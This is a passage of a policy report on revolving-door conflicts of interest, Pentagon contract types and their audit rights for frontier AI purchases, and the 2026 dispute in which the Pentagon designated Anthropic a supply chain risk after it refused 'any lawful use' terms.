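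### What happens to defense companies' shares and contracts

Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, used share prices to study appointments to the Pentagon. They gathered the job histories of all 383 people who had held Senate-confirmed Pentagon posts under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama. They then calculated each company's abnormal return on the day news broke that one of its people was going to the Pentagon. The abnormal return is the part of the share price change that the stock's usual relation to the market does not explain.

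The average one-day abnormal return across 85 announcements was 0.82 percent, or about $820 million for a company worth $100 billion. The effect was larger for top posts and for appointments that investors had not expected, and it disappeared when Luechinger and Moser ran the same test on placebo events. When companies hired people from the Pentagon, their shares rose by 0.79 percent, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

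The first result is more troubling because a company that loses an executive to the Pentagon gains no new expertise, whereas one that hires a former official gets an employee who may be worth the money. Investors who bid up the shares of companies that lost executives presumably expected friendlier decisions, better access or better information. They may have been wrong, since share prices reflect expectations and Luechinger and Moser did not observe what the appointees went on to do. Luechinger and Moser also cite an earlier study that found no significant market reaction to news about Vice President Dick Cheney among companies with ties to him.

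*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), the largest recent study, examines actual contracts. It traces the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one leader who had worked in a federal agency. The Pentagon was the most common source of what the paper calls direct transitions, in which a person joins the firm within two years of leaving government.

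After a firm hired someone directly from a government agency, its yearly chance of getting a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. This was an increase of a little over two percentage points, because the starting chance was low. In an average year, only 2.75 percent of the pairs of firms and agencies in the sample had a contract. Firms that hired people who had left government long before saw no such gain, which suggests that recent knowledge or contacts mattered.

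Emery and Faccio conclude that firms mostly hire former officials for what they know, not to repay favors. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because the chance of a contract was already 75 percent higher in the year before the hire. That is consistent with capture, but also with firms recruiting from an agency once they had started doing more business with it. Emery and Faccio found no link with the most powerful officials, who would have had the most favors to offer. Contracts also did not fall significantly when the former official left the firm.

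Changes made after contracts were signed matter more for oversight. Firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract after hiring a former official, and their price increases were 24 percent larger. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, where unforeseen technical problems are a less plausible explanation. A firm can bid low to win a contract and raise the price later, and someone who knows the agency's procedures can help it do so. Emery and Faccio put the total cost at nearly $30 billion over the period in their summary of the research, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025). By comparison, the fifteen agencies that bought the most from firms in their data signed contracts worth about $1.2 trillion.

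The study presents its findings as descriptive, and its statistical controls cannot rule out every other explanation. But it shows why the schooling theory is less reassuring than it first seems, since officials who were honest in office can still make the government worse off after they leave.

In Japan, ministries arrange jobs for their own retirees. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) draws on a decade of records showing the first job every former Japanese civil servant took after leaving government. Companies that hired senior officials from the elite economic ministries received more government loans in the following years. Lower-ranking officials, whom companies had little interest in hiring, tended to go to nonprofits linked to the ministries, and those nonprofits then received larger government contracts. Their contracts also showed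 financial irregularities that Incerti did not find at comparable nonprofits without such ties.

Incerti argues that the ministries also gain, since having a former official inside an outside organization lets them keep influencing it. An intelligence agency or military command could likewise gain influence over an AI developer through former staff who work there, though American writing on defense contractors usually treats the company as the one influencing the government.

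### Patent examiners, SEC lawyers and bank supervisors

The best evidence on how officials behave before they leave government comes from outside defense, because other agencies keep better public records of individual decisions. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, junior examiners decide whether to grant a patent and often leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

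Examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Better applications are an unlikely explanation, because the patent office assigns applications within each technical group roughly at random, and Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare the same examiner's treatment of different firms. Examiners also favored other potential employers, with grant rates 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that eventually hired them. The pattern was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

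This leniency left the public with weaker patents. Patents received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later inventors, a common measure of quality, when the examiner went on to work for the firm that filed them.

The evidence on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, looks quite different. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether the case also went to criminal prosecutors, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

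SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while in office. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm of median specialization, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had handled cases with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest.

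This study's data leave out investigations that ended without charges, because the SEC does not disclose them. That gap matters a great deal for oversight, since dropping a case is the biggest favor a lawyer could do for a future employer's client. The researchers tried to address the gap indirectly by looking at prominent cases that the agency could hardly have dropped, and they found no sign of leniency in those.

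Research on banking also favors the schooling explanation. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online résumés of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. They found more movement in both directions when enforcement was intense, whereas the capture explanation predicts that banks would hire more when regulators are lenient. This evidence is coarser, because the data cover whole states and periods and cannot show how an individual examiner treated the bank that later offered a job.

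Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after hiring a former regulator, especially one from an agency that supervises risk directly. The firms' share prices also rose by an average of 0.6 percent on the day the hire was announced. A higher share price after a hire is therefore not proof of favoritism, because investors may be welcoming a former regulator who makes the company safer.

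### Why the results differ, and which fit AI

The patent examiners and the SEC lawyers had similar ambitions, but their prospective employers benefited from different behavior. A patent firm wants its applications granted, so an examiner can please it by granting them. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC sells its knowledge of how the agency enforces the law, and it gets more clients when the agency enforces the law aggressively. Zheng's *The revolving door* generalizes this into a theory of "market expansion", in which officials have a reason to increase demand for the services they will later sell.

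Visibility also matters, because officials can build a reputation for toughness only where people can see it. An SEC case ends up in court, where future employers can watch the lawyer at work. Supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, and few outsiders would notice one lenient grant among thousands.

Moves from government to large companies also appear to vary by agency. In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors examined 6,430 directors and executives of the largest listed American companies. They found 83 who had come from the military and 30 from civilian jobs at the Pentagon, but few or none from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. They argue that restrictions on such moves should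 vary with the agency and the job.

Someone who tests AI models for the government is in a similar position to the patent examiner. Developers pay far more than the government does. The tester makes technical judgments that outsiders can seldom check, and almost nobody can check those made on classified work. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so the tester knows who the likely employers are.

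In other respects the tester is closer to the SEC lawyer. Developers employ their own teams to find dangerous behavior in models, and a government scientist who finds a serious flaw has shown the skill those teams want. A published finding would help that scientist's reputation more than a confidential one. The incentive to be tough therefore depends partly on the freedom to publish, which is one of the four tests of a good overseer.

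It is harder to predict how job prospects would affect officials who buy AI for the Pentagon. They want the product to work, but they also need it delivered, and the developer's sales staff would be better able than its safety staff to reward them with a job. Emery and Faccio's findings on contracts probably apply best to these officials, though the findings concern price, not safety. No study has measured whether an official's job prospects change the chance that a dangerous flaw gets reported.

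### The waiting periods and their gaps

Federal law allows Pentagon officials to join contractors but limits what some of those officials may do there. GAO described the main rules as they stood in 2021.

| Limit | Who is covered | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting pay from a contractor | Officials who held certain acquisition roles, or made certain payment decisions, on contracts above $10 million | One year |
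| Contacting the former agency to influence it for an employer | Senior officials | One year |
| Lobbying the executive branch on Pentagon matters, including help behind the scenes | One- and two-star officers and equivalent civilians | One year |
| The same lobbying limit | Three- and four-star officers and equivalent civilians | Two years |
| Contacting the government about a specific matter, such as a contract, that was under the official's responsibility in the last year of service | All former officials | Two years |
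| Contacting the government about a specific matter the official worked on personally and substantially | All former officials | Life |

These rules are permissive. Except where the lobbying limits apply, former officials may work behind the scenes, even on contracts they once ran, as long as someone else contacts the government and they share no confidential information. The ban on pay also exempts any division or affiliate that does not make the same or a similar product, so an official who had bought rocket launches from SpaceX could, in principle, go straight to work on its AI models.

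The ban on pay covers officials involved in purchasing. A government scientist who evaluates a model but has no role in any purchase could go to work for its developer immediately after leaving government. The lifetime limit on contacting the government about a matter might still apply, but it would not stop the scientist from taking the job or from wanting it during the evaluation.

Enforcement is limited. The law does not require the Pentagon to track where its officials work after they leave, and its inspector general told GAO that the office did not count violations. GAO knew of only a handful of reported cases among former Pentagon staff in a decade. In one, a product manager looked for work at Amazon and elsewhere while helping to plan a large cloud contract. The inspector general found that he had made false statements about his dealings with Amazon, but the Justice Department declined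 to prosecute. After the 2021 report, the Pentagon began drafting a rule that would require contractors to vouch that their employees comply with the lobbying limits.

Longer waiting periods might help. Emery and Faccio cite Tenekedjieva (2020), which found that laws restricting state insurance commissioners' moves into industry led to stricter oversight. But a ban that covers only the company an official dealt with would miss some of the problem, because patent examiners also favored firms that were only potential employers.

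Tougher rules on job moves would make recruitment harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as a case for cooling-off periods, which could deter talented people from joining the government. Bank regulators have already become harder to retain. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of regulators who started in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008, and that the best educated left soonest. The trade-off is probably sharper in AI, where developers and government testing bodies compete for the same few people. A modest compromise would be to require testers to withdraw from work on any developer they are discussing a job with, and to pay them enough that fewer want to leave.

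Owning shares creates a simpler conflict of interest than moving between jobs, because an official can profit from a decision without changing jobs. Luechinger and Moser mention a Senate rule that, in 2010, required Pentagon appointees to sell their stocks and bonds in more than 48,000 companies with defense contracts. The rule would not have covered a White House or Commerce Department official who shaped AI policy while holding a stake in an AI company.

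### Nakasone, Detachment 201 and Burns

In June 2024 OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star general who had led the National Security Agency until that February, would join its board and the board's safety and security committee. The move was lawful, and capture is an unlikely explanation for it, because the Pentagon announced its $200 million agreement with OpenAI well over a year after he left office. He also had obvious expertise in protecting computer systems from foreign spies, which a developer with valuable models needs.

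The appointment's effect on OpenAI is harder to determine. Based on Emery and Faccio's averages, we would expect OpenAI to get more government business, and it did. But Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling within about a month, so his presence explains little about OpenAI's award. The limits on lobbying by a former four-star officer last up to two years, and they never prevented him from advising OpenAI's managers on how to deal with the Pentagon.

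The NSA's role in testing frontier models is a more lasting concern, because some of the people who assess OpenAI's models may once have worked under a man who is now on the company's board. This would not necessarily make them lenient, and his familiarity with the agency could make cooperation easier. But a seat on a company's safety committee is not independent oversight, because directors owe a duty to the company.

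The Army went further in June 2025, when it commissioned four technologists as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise on technology. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, and Kevin Weil of OpenAI were serving executives. The fourth, Bob McGrew, was a former head of research at OpenAI who was then advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

Waiting periods can't address this arrangement because the officers hold both jobs at once. No one has studied a close equivalent. The appointees Luechinger and Moser studied came from industry, but they held high office and had given up their company posts. The reservists have less authority but a more immediate conflict of interest. The law bars them from official work that affects their own finances, but that rule is difficult to apply when an officer advises the Army on which technologies to adopt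 and works for a company that sells several of them. The Army gets advice from people who know the technology far better than most officers, but it could get the same advice from them as civilians, without giving them rank in an organization that buys from their companies.

Collin Burns worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI, its unit for testing frontier models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that he left after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

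The department gave a blander account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided, while he was still joining, to move in a different direction. By then the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

It was reasonable to worry about Burns's appointment because he would have moved almost directly from Anthropic to CAISI, which tests the models of Anthropic and its competitors. He might have been too lenient with former colleagues or too hard on their rivals. The evidence on people who enter government from industry is mixed. SEC lawyers who came from private practice behaved like other SEC lawyers, but investors expected Pentagon appointees to be useful to their old companies.

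A safeguard against that risk would set out in advance how recently someone may have worked for a developer, whether they may keep shares, and which decisions they must leave to a deputy, and it would apply to every developer. That differs from what happened to Burns, who had also worked at OpenAI, though none of the published accounts gives that as a reason for his removal. The Army had commissioned an executive who still worked at OpenAI. The Army is in a different department, and its reservists do not run a testing program, but the contrast suggests that the administration had no general objection to ties with AI companies.

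Political exclusion explains the public evidence better than a conflict of interest does. If the Post's account is right, Burns's connection with a company that had fallen out with the government counted against him. The department has not published a conflict-of-interest finding.

CAISI still had scientific leadership after his removal. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked for nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the government. But Fall resigned after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

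The episode bears directly on the second of the four tests, independence of budget and appointment. Studies of the revolving door are about whether an overseer might favor a company in the hope of a job there. A CAISI director who had watched Burns leave would worry instead about losing his current job over a positive finding about a company out of favor with the White House.

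## What a defense contract lets the government inspect

The Pentagon's rights to inspect a supplier depend on the type of contract, and it seems to have bought much of its frontier AI through a type that carries few of them. Military work may therefore bring AI developers less scrutiny than the history of defense contracting gives good reason to expect. Companies that sell to the Pentagon have traditionally had to show it financial records that no ordinary customer could demand.

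### The powers behind a standard contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that sets many of a contract's clauses. Its strictest provisions apply to things with no market price. When only one shipyard can build a submarine, the Navy has no rival offers to compare, so the law requires the shipyard to show what the work will cost.

The shipyard does this with certified cost or pricing data, which are figures it formally declares to be accurate, complete and current. If the figures are wrong, the government can reduce the price afterward. The duty applies to large contracts that lack real price competition. Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025) gives the threshold as $2.5 million, which the draft defense act for fiscal 2026 would raise to $10 million for contracts signed after June 2026.

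Under a cost-plus contract, the company bills the government for what it spends. The FAR's cost principles determine which expenses count, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, checks the bills against the company's records. Auditors are supposed to catch improper charges, but they missed the bribes that Sperry billed to the government through consultants' fees.

The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena a supplier's documents regardless of contract type, but the office has limited independence. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025, and the secretary of defense can stop an inquiry that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, provided Congress is told. GAO does better on the four tests because it works for Congress, publishes most of its reports, and can expect agencies to tell Congress how they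 will respond to its recommendations, though it cannot force them to comply.

The False Claims Act lets employees and others sue on the government's behalf if they know that a company knowingly made a false claim for federal money. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and the person who sued usually gets between 15 and 30 percent of the money. The Act also forbids retaliation. It covers any demand for federal money, so it applies to AI developers under every kind of agreement with the government.

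The Act is a weak tool for safety, though, because it punishes false statements rather than dangerous products. If a developer never promised the Pentagon that its model had passed a certain test, there may be no false statement to sue over. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government knows a supplier has broken a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An engineer who sued over a flaw in a model could therefore lose because the military knew about the flaw and paid in full anyway.

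### What falls away for commercial products

The government drops most of the cost rules when it buys something already on sale to the public. Sales to other customers are supposed to keep the price fair, so the seller provides no certified cost data and usually charges a fixed price. A chatbot subscription easily fits this category. GAO can still inspect records under a standard clause for commercial contracts, which requires the seller to make them available at its offices for GAO to examine or copy, according to the Federal Register's *Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit* (2022).

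Congress went further in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Section 1826 exempts "nontraditional defense contractors" from having to provide certified cost data, follow the cost principles or meet the Pentagon's rules for contractors' business systems, as the procurement lawyer Dan Ramish explained in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025). The exemption covers contracts, subcontracts and other agreements. *A Field Guide to NDC Status* (2026), by the law firm McCarter & English, says that the exemption took effect immediately and has no dollar limit, and that most contracting officers were still unaware of it five months later. The Pentagon can waive the exemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

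A nontraditional contractor is any company that has gone at least a year without a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Large companies with government experience can qualify, and GAO puts Microsoft in this category. Frontier developers that sell mainly to businesses and consumers may well qualify too. If they do, even a cost-plus contract would no longer give the Pentagon the traditional view of their costs.

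### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement (OT) is a defense agreement made outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the parties negotiate its terms. Congress first allowed OTs in 1989, for research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and later extended them to prototypes and production across the Pentagon. They exist to attract companies that would refuse to set up a special accounting system for one customer.

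*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies Anthropic's July 2025 award as a two-year prototype OT, and a June 2025 Pentagon contract notice described OpenAI's award as a fixed-amount prototype OT. But DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* called all four deals indefinite-delivery contracts, a form used under the FAR. OpenAI did not identify the legal form of its February 2026 agreement for classified work.

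The form matters because an OT requires little by default. The Department of Defense's *DoD OT Guide* (2023) tells officials that audits are mostly a matter for negotiation and that fixed-amount agreements generally should not provide for any. It advises them to exhaust other ways of judging a price before asking for cost information. If the price is fixed and the Pentagon pays at set milestones, the supplier may have to report little or nothing on its performance. The law also exempts proposals, confidential business plans and some technical information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act for five years.

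GAO does have a statutory right to see records under larger OTs, but with several conditions, which the Pentagon set out in a rule in the Federal Register (2001):

- The agreement must provide for more than $5 million in total payments.
- A company is exempt if, in the year before the agreement, it had no other contract or agreement that let a government body audit it. The exemption can also apply to a single division.
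- If the company's only agreements in that year were OTs or certain cooperative agreements, GAO may see only the types of record that those agreements opened to the government.
- The head of the contracting office can waive GAO's access in the public interest, but must first notify GAO and the armed services committees and give a reason.
- GAO may examine only records that directly pertain to the agreement, and its access ends three years after the final payment.

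The rule does not require a company to create records for GAO that it would not otherwise keep. The second condition could matter for a developer that has reached the government only through other companies' platforms. A company that has sold directly to the government under a commercial contract cannot use that exemption, because those contracts allow GAO audits. The Department of Defense's proposed update, *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), would keep GAO's access and a separate right for the department itself. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still showed the older text in July 2026.

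As the 2024 proposal describes the law, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days ahead of any prototype OT worth more than $500 million. A prototype OT worth between $100 million and $500 million needs a written finding by a senior purchasing official, but not advance notice to Congress. The four frontier AI agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but at $200 million each, none would have required that notice as a separate OT.

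### How well the Pentagon tracks its OTs

The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transaction agreements (OTs) for prototypes and production in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The Pentagon cannot reliably tell what became of the prototypes. Its report to Congress for fiscal 2023 listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype OTs, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and most of the rest were OTs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of that year's data request.

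The Pentagon's records also don't always identify the company doing the work. Many OTs go through consortia, groups of companies with a management organization that passes on the money. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, 395 of the 2,431 records GAO reviewed named the management organization instead of the company that did the work. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, but agreement does not always lead to quick change. After an inquiry from Congress in November 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general issued an advisory on OTs (DoD OIG, 2023). The advisory made no new recommendations because those from the office's April 2021 audit already addressed the problems and were still open.

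These record-keeping failures do not show that the Pentagon failed to supervise any particular AI model. But Congress cannot easily oversee a class of agreements if the department cannot give it an accurate list of what those agreements produced.

GAO looked at 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OTs and found that 10 planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly to see contractors' costs better and reduce the risk of overpaying. The sample was not designed to represent all programs. For software, however, the secretary of defense made OTs the default in March 2025 for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway.

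### The same $200 million purchase under three contracts

The type of agreement the Pentagon signs with a developer affects who may inspect that developer. If the Pentagon wanted to spend $200 million adapting a frontier model for intelligence analysts, for example, it could pay the developer's costs plus a fee, buy a commercial service at a fixed price, or sign a fixed-amount other transaction (OT) agreement.

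| Material | Cost-plus contract | Commercial purchase | Fixed-amount OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Pentagon auditors and GAO; certified estimates too, unless the work was competed or the developer is nontraditional | No certified data and normally no Pentagon cost audit; GAO can examine records tied to the contract | Normally no Pentagon audit; GAO above $5 million, with the exceptions above |
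| Test results | The Pentagon can test the work as it proceeds; it sees the developer's own tests if the contract orders them | The Pentagon can test what it receives; it sees the developer's own tests only if the seller agrees | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Incident reports | Cyberattacks affecting protected defense data; dangerous model behavior only if the contract requires it | Similar, though off-the-shelf products can escape the cyber rule | Security rules for protected data still apply; the rest is negotiated |
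| Model internals | Only what the license grants | Usually nothing beyond the commercial license | Only what the license grants |

The inspector general can demand documents in all three cases. Where GAO has access, it can ask for test results or incident reports that directly pertain to the agreement. Either office may find that a record doesn't exist because the developer had no reason to keep it.

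The biggest differences are in the first row. The standard clauses were written mostly for auditing prices rather than overseeing safety. An auditor can establish that a developer spent $3 million on safety testing without learning whether the model passed. Cost records could offer a clue, for example by showing that the developer billed almost no hours for testing, but they are a poor substitute for the results. A fixed-price purchase with no audit rights could still require a developer to hand over every test and report every serious failure within a day.

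Even the largest weapons programs have often left the Pentagon without the technical information it wanted. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes a 2006 GAO report on systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, for which the Army or the Air Force lacked the technical data rights it needed to carry out its maintenance plans. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide on negotiating such rights for AI, mainly so that it could modify and upgrade what it bought. A right to repair a system could also help someone examine it, but the guide's purpose was to avoid dependence on one supplier.

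An AI model's most revealing material is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the government could do far more with the weights than with access to the model alone. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not answer the publication's questions.

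DefenseScoop also asked the Pentagon how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards. An official replied that the department would assess risks during the prototype work and follow "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Shanahan thought the official should at least have mentioned testing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that proper evaluation takes much longer than the awards had allowed, and pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational test office. Neither Shanahan nor Khlaaf had seen the department's files, so the reply is evidence of poor disclosure but doesn't prove that nobody had tested the models.

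### What the published contract papers provide for

The four agreements that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 give the Pentagon information that an ordinary customer would not get. Each has an "information sharing" provision, under which the developer and the Pentagon brief each other and hold tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis on paper. The developer may also receive the Pentagon's test datasets.

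This access is useful, but it is an exchange between partners. The published wording provides for briefings and feedback but gives officials no right to enter a laboratory, read a raw test log or question a safety researcher in private. The government blacked out descriptions of later additions to the work, so the agreements might contain stronger rights that are not public.

The agreements also call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which developers predict the dangers of future models. The stated aim is to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Khlaaf regards this as a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have focused on risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She called the arrangement a "subversion of democratic processes".

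Her criticism is fair if the forecasts replace independent tests. But developers know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so a customer should ask them for forecasts. The forecasts would be much more useful if a separate body later compared them with what the models did and published the results. None of the released text provides for that.

OpenAI's February 27 amendment places engineers inside military units, where they might notice misuse or a malfunction before anyone else. But they are there to help the military use the system, and they work for the company that sells it, so they don't provide independent oversight.

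The amendment's "System Oversight" section might do more, but it is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lets OpenAI monitor the military's use of the model, lets the military monitor OpenAI, or only assigns responsibility for keeping the software running.

Outsiders cannot be sure which contract documents are final. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) traces the request for "minimal refusal rates" to a contract version labeled P00003. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version with that label. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version containing the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had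 contacted OpenAI.

OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause and that the company rejected it. Both parties say the papers were drafts released in error, which may well be true, since negotiators often circulate several versions under one number. But the news organization that went to court to get these contracts still could not establish what one of them required.

### Regulation by contract

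Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School, uses the phrase "regulation by contract" for how the United States now sets many of its rules on military AI. Her main objection is that a contract binds only the parties who signed it. A limit on surveillance in OpenAI's agreement doesn't restrict how the Pentagon uses xAI's model, and OpenAI and the Pentagon can change that limit without a vote or a public hearing. A statute would cover every supplier and last until Congress changed it.

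She also argues that contracts give a developer little power to stop misuse in time. Under a standard contract, a supplier in a dispute with the government normally has to keep working while the case proceeds, and can usually win only money. The law governing those disputes does not apply to OTs, so a developer with an OT has only the procedures it negotiated. It could terminate the agreement if the terms allow, but only after the misuse has happened. A developer whose model reaches the military through another company's platform may have to rely on its contract with that company.

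In February 2026, OpenAI accepted a term that lets the government put its models to "any lawful use". Under the agreement, existing laws and Pentagon policies governed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI said these applied "as they exist today". After a public backlash, Altman announced on March 2 that the parties had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that Defense Department intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

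Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the new wording: the Pentagon is the first to decide what the applicable laws permit, and the word "intentionally" might exclude information about Americans that the system produces while doing another task. In the contract's defense, the parties added an explicit limit within days, which Congress could hardly have done. But they added it because of public anger, and they could make the next change when the public isn't paying attention.

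OpenAI replies that it does not depend on the wording alone. It says it runs the model only in the cloud, where it controls access and monitoring, and that its "safety stack" of technical safeguards includes classifiers that detect forbidden uses. It can update these itself, and staff with security clearances stay involved. The company says this lets it check independently that the military is respecting its limits.

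Tillipman accepts that the safeguards may be the most meaningful protection on offer, because software can block a request before any harm occurs and a lawsuit cannot. She questions what happens when they block something lawful. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Pentagon told officials to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military uses. Altman told employees that OpenAI does not get to make operational decisions, and that he hoped the quality of its models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. That would give OpenAI a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, which it could do without changing the contract.

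An outsider can check very little of this. The clauses OpenAI has quoted and the redacted amendment are public. They show that the company negotiated some limits, but not how the full agreement defines surveillance or which provision prevails in a conflict. The safeguards are harder to assess because OpenAI does not say in its public account of them how many requests the classifiers have blocked, how many forbidden ones they have missed, or whether the cleared staff can see enough of a classified operation to recognize misuse.

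GAO could ask for some of that evidence if the agreement contains the access clause and no official has waived it. Logs that OpenAI keeps to run its safeguards would arguably pertain directly to the agreement, and GAO could report on them to Congress even if much of the report had to stay classified. Congress created this right of access mainly to track spending, but GAO could use it to avoid relying on what OpenAI or the Pentagon says.

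## What happens when a developer refuses the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for everything the law allows. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and from every defense contractor. The two court cases that followed made public the emails, deadlines and internal reasoning that usually stay secret in such disputes.

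### From the January memo to the March designation

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's terms always barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

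In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand a general rule on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy memo that gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. As Tillipman notes, Hegseth also argued in the memo that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

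Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

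Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic official's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

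Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

The formal justification came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

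### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with similar wording. Challenges under each law go to a different court, and Anthropic sued in both on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on military systems through global suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
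| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" the product |
| Warning to the supplier | None required beforehand, but the Pentagon must notify Congress | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
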